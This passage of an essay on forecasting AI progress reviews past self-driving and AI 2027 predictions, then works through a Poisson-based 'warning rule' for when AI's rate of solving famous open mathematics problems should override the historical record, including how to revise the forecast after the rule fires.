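Self-driving cars followed a similar course. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021, and Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. It now gives hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week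 in several American cities, but people still drive nearly all cars themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewee compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, since the cars have to win approval city by city.

AI Forecast Ledger counts only one of its five settled forecasts as correct. It collects the loudest predictions, though, and has the same fault as Mueller's list of failed warnings. Forecasts that are both detailed and bold can be off by much less. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 percent of the expected pace, which they raised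 to about 75 percent in July. (Both worked on the scenario, so they were grading themselves.)

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test scores and to expect its effects on jobs and streets too early. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions, as Narayanan and Kapoor did. Nardo concludes that a good record on capabilities is little evidence of accuracy about politics or the economy, which will increasingly decide how AI turns out. A forecaster should therefore set a separate warning rule for each question. When AI wins a gold medal in mathematics, she has reason to drop her old expectations about AI and mathematics, but hardly any reason to drop those about hospital hiring.

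### A warning rule for mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test a warning rule because the outcomes are clear and the record is long. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted those that people or AI systems had resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, compared with a maximum of four in any earlier year.

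Suppose a forecaster had decided at the start of 2026 to rely on the historical record until something told her to stop. To be cautious, she takes the record year as normal. Four a year is two in six months. If solutions arrive independently at a steady average rate, the number in six months follows the Poisson distribution:

P(n) = e^(−λ) × λ^n / n!

where the symbols have these meanings:

- P(n) is the chance of exactly n solutions in the period.
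- λ (lambda) is the average number of solutions per period, here 2.
- e is the constant 2.718.
- n! is n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, with 0! equal to 1.

The chance of no solutions is e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. One and two solutions each have a 27.1 percent chance, and the chances fall quickly after that. The chances of zero through six add up to 99.5 percent, which leaves about 0.5 percent for seven or more. So she writes down that she will stop relying on the record if there are seven solutions in six months.

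The count reached 32. If the solutions had been evenly spaced, one would have arrived about every six days. The seventh would have triggered the rule after about six weeks, without anyone needing a theory of why AI had become good at mathematics.

A false alarm is even less likely at the rate of an ordinary year. The 32 exceeded the total for 1992 to 2025, so the long-run average was below one a year, and at that rate the chance of seven in six months is less than one in a million. The cautious rate is still worth using because she will apply the rule repeatedly. A 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm at each half-yearly check adds up to about 17 percent over 20 years.

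The weak point is the assumption that problems are solved independently. A new method may solve several related problems at once, and a company may save up its results and publish them together. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of these problems are fully solved and that the model solved special cases of another 27 percent. A count of solved problems would treat that day's results as hundreds of independent events, although one model produced them all.

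If solutions always come in bunches of four and the average is still two per half-year, there is one bunch a year.

| Rule stops reliance on the record at | Chance of a false alarm if solutions are independent | If they come in bunches of four |
|---|---|---|
| 5 solutions | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| 7 solutions | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| 9 solutions | 0.02% | 1.4% |
| 13 solutions | Almost zero | 0.2% |

If the count rises in bunches of four, two lucky breakthroughs in one half-year are enough to reach seven, which raises the false alarm rate from 0.5 to 9 percent. A forecaster who expects such bunches would want a threshold of 13. The actual count is well above that. When the average is half a bunch every six months, the chance of eight bunches in that time is below one in ten million.

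Instead of raising the threshold, she could require that the seven solutions come from at least three research groups or methods. A single large release would be less likely to trigger this test, but the test would trigger late if one company pulled far ahead, which is quite possible in AI.

She also has to say what counts as solved, and when. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but some had been solved years earlier and the solutions had only just been noticed, so the rule should go by the date of the proof. The list of 100 should also be fixed before the counting starts, because a famous new solution leads people to write papers about the problem, which would raise it in a ranking based on mentions. The rule also has to allow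 for proofs that sometimes fail. OpenAI withdrew three of its October results within days and repaired fourteen others.

Even a rule with these defects would have been useful to people forecasting the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. Mathematicians had solved only one since the prizes were announced in 2000. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035 for an AI system to solve one on its own and have the proof published in a journal. Fortune (2026) lists a run of results that gave plenty of warning, beginning with the Olympiad in mid-2025, continuing with an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős in May 2026, and reaching the Jacobian conjecture in July. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. The Metaculus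 question may stay open for a while, since it asks for an AI working independently, but anyone who used that median to predict when AI would help solve one of the problems would have been nine years off.

### After the warning

When the rule fires, the forecaster should first find out what changed, because that determines how much of the old record she can keep. After the school opens, the baker should throw out her old average. The weekly pattern, in which Saturday was always the best day, has probably changed too, because the new customers come on school days. The ratio of white loaves to brown might still hold.

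In mathematics, the old rate of solutions depended on how many people worked on a problem and for how long. AI changed both, so the old rate no longer helps predict new solutions. Other parts of the record still seem to hold, such as the share of results that are counterexamples. In djbinder's count of the 300 most-discussed problems, a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In the OpenAI release, the share was 21 percent. Old cases can therefore still give a forecaster some help in judging whether an open conjecture is true.

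She should not replace the old rate with the rate since the break. At 32 solutions every six months, the other 68 problems on the list would all be solved in about a year. The pace could slow because the remaining problems are probably harder on average, or rise because the models are improving, and six months of data can't show which effect is larger.

A better starting point is the new process itself, where she can look up how many problems people give to AI and what share it solves. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63 percent of 372, or about 234, which is roughly 6 percent of those it tried. That rate suggests about 12 solutions for a list of 200 similar problems, but the 45 percent success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement would give 90. The difference depends largely on which problems the company chose and how much computing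 power it used, so she should find those out next. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI got its best result on the Riemann zeta function outside this standard procedure, so 6 percent is probably too low for the most famous problems.

Until there are more data, it helps to forecast over shorter periods, as respondents to Epoch AI's survey did, and to start from the latest figures. It also helps to look for other forecasts that made the same assumption. A forecast that treated human effort as the limit in theoretical computer science, for example, has a similar problem even if no rule for that field has been triggered yet.

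The new forecast needs its own warning rule, this time with both a lower and an upper limit. Suppose she guesses that half as many of the top 100 problems, or 16, will be solved in the next six months. The Poisson formula gives chances of about 1 percent each for seven or fewer and for 26 or more. If solutions come in bunches, the limits should be wider. If the count is seven or below, the rush of 2026 was partly a backlog of problems that the new models could solve at once, and she should lower the rate. If it is 26 or above, the models are improving faster than the problems are getting harder.
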